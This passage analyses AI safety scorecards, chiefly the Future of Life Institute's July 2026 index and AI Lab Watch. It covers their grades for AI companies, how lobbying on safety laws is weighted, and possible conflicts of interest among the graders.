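The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most recent scorecard to consider labs' policy positions. It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in the areas they know best. One indicator in the information-sharing area, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers how a company tries to shape safety laws through public statements, testimony, responses to consultations, and membership of groups that lobby.

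| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

Policy engagement has no published grade of its own. It is one of ten indicators in one of six equally weighted areas, so it would make up about 1.7% of the overall grade if the experts weighted the ten equally, though they can weight them as they like. Anthropic's B+ is therefore weak evidence about its lobbying. The institute's written findings are more useful. The institute says that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it advises the first two companies to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.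 It didn't give Anthropic that advice, but it told the company to reverse the February changes to its safety policy.

The institute collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill. It also has views of its own, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed a member of Encode's staff. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether her grades for OpenAI differed from the others'.

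Stein-Perlman (2025) scores AI companies on his site, AI Lab Watch. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, he gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. The category measures whether a company is preparing for dangerous abilities to arrive soon and for safety to be difficult. Google DeepMind scored highest even though its parent company had opposed SB 1047, so a lab's planning may not match its lobbying. Stein-Perlman lists the companies' policy positions on a separate page. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover any changes from 2026.

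The institute's definition of policy engagement doesn't mention a rule's effect on a company's rivals, so a lab could earn credit for backing a strict law that mainly hurt its rivals. The index quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who believes that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. It presents his remark as evidence of how Mistral talks about extreme risks, and dismissing those risks counts against a company on that indicator. It doesn't examine whether he is right.
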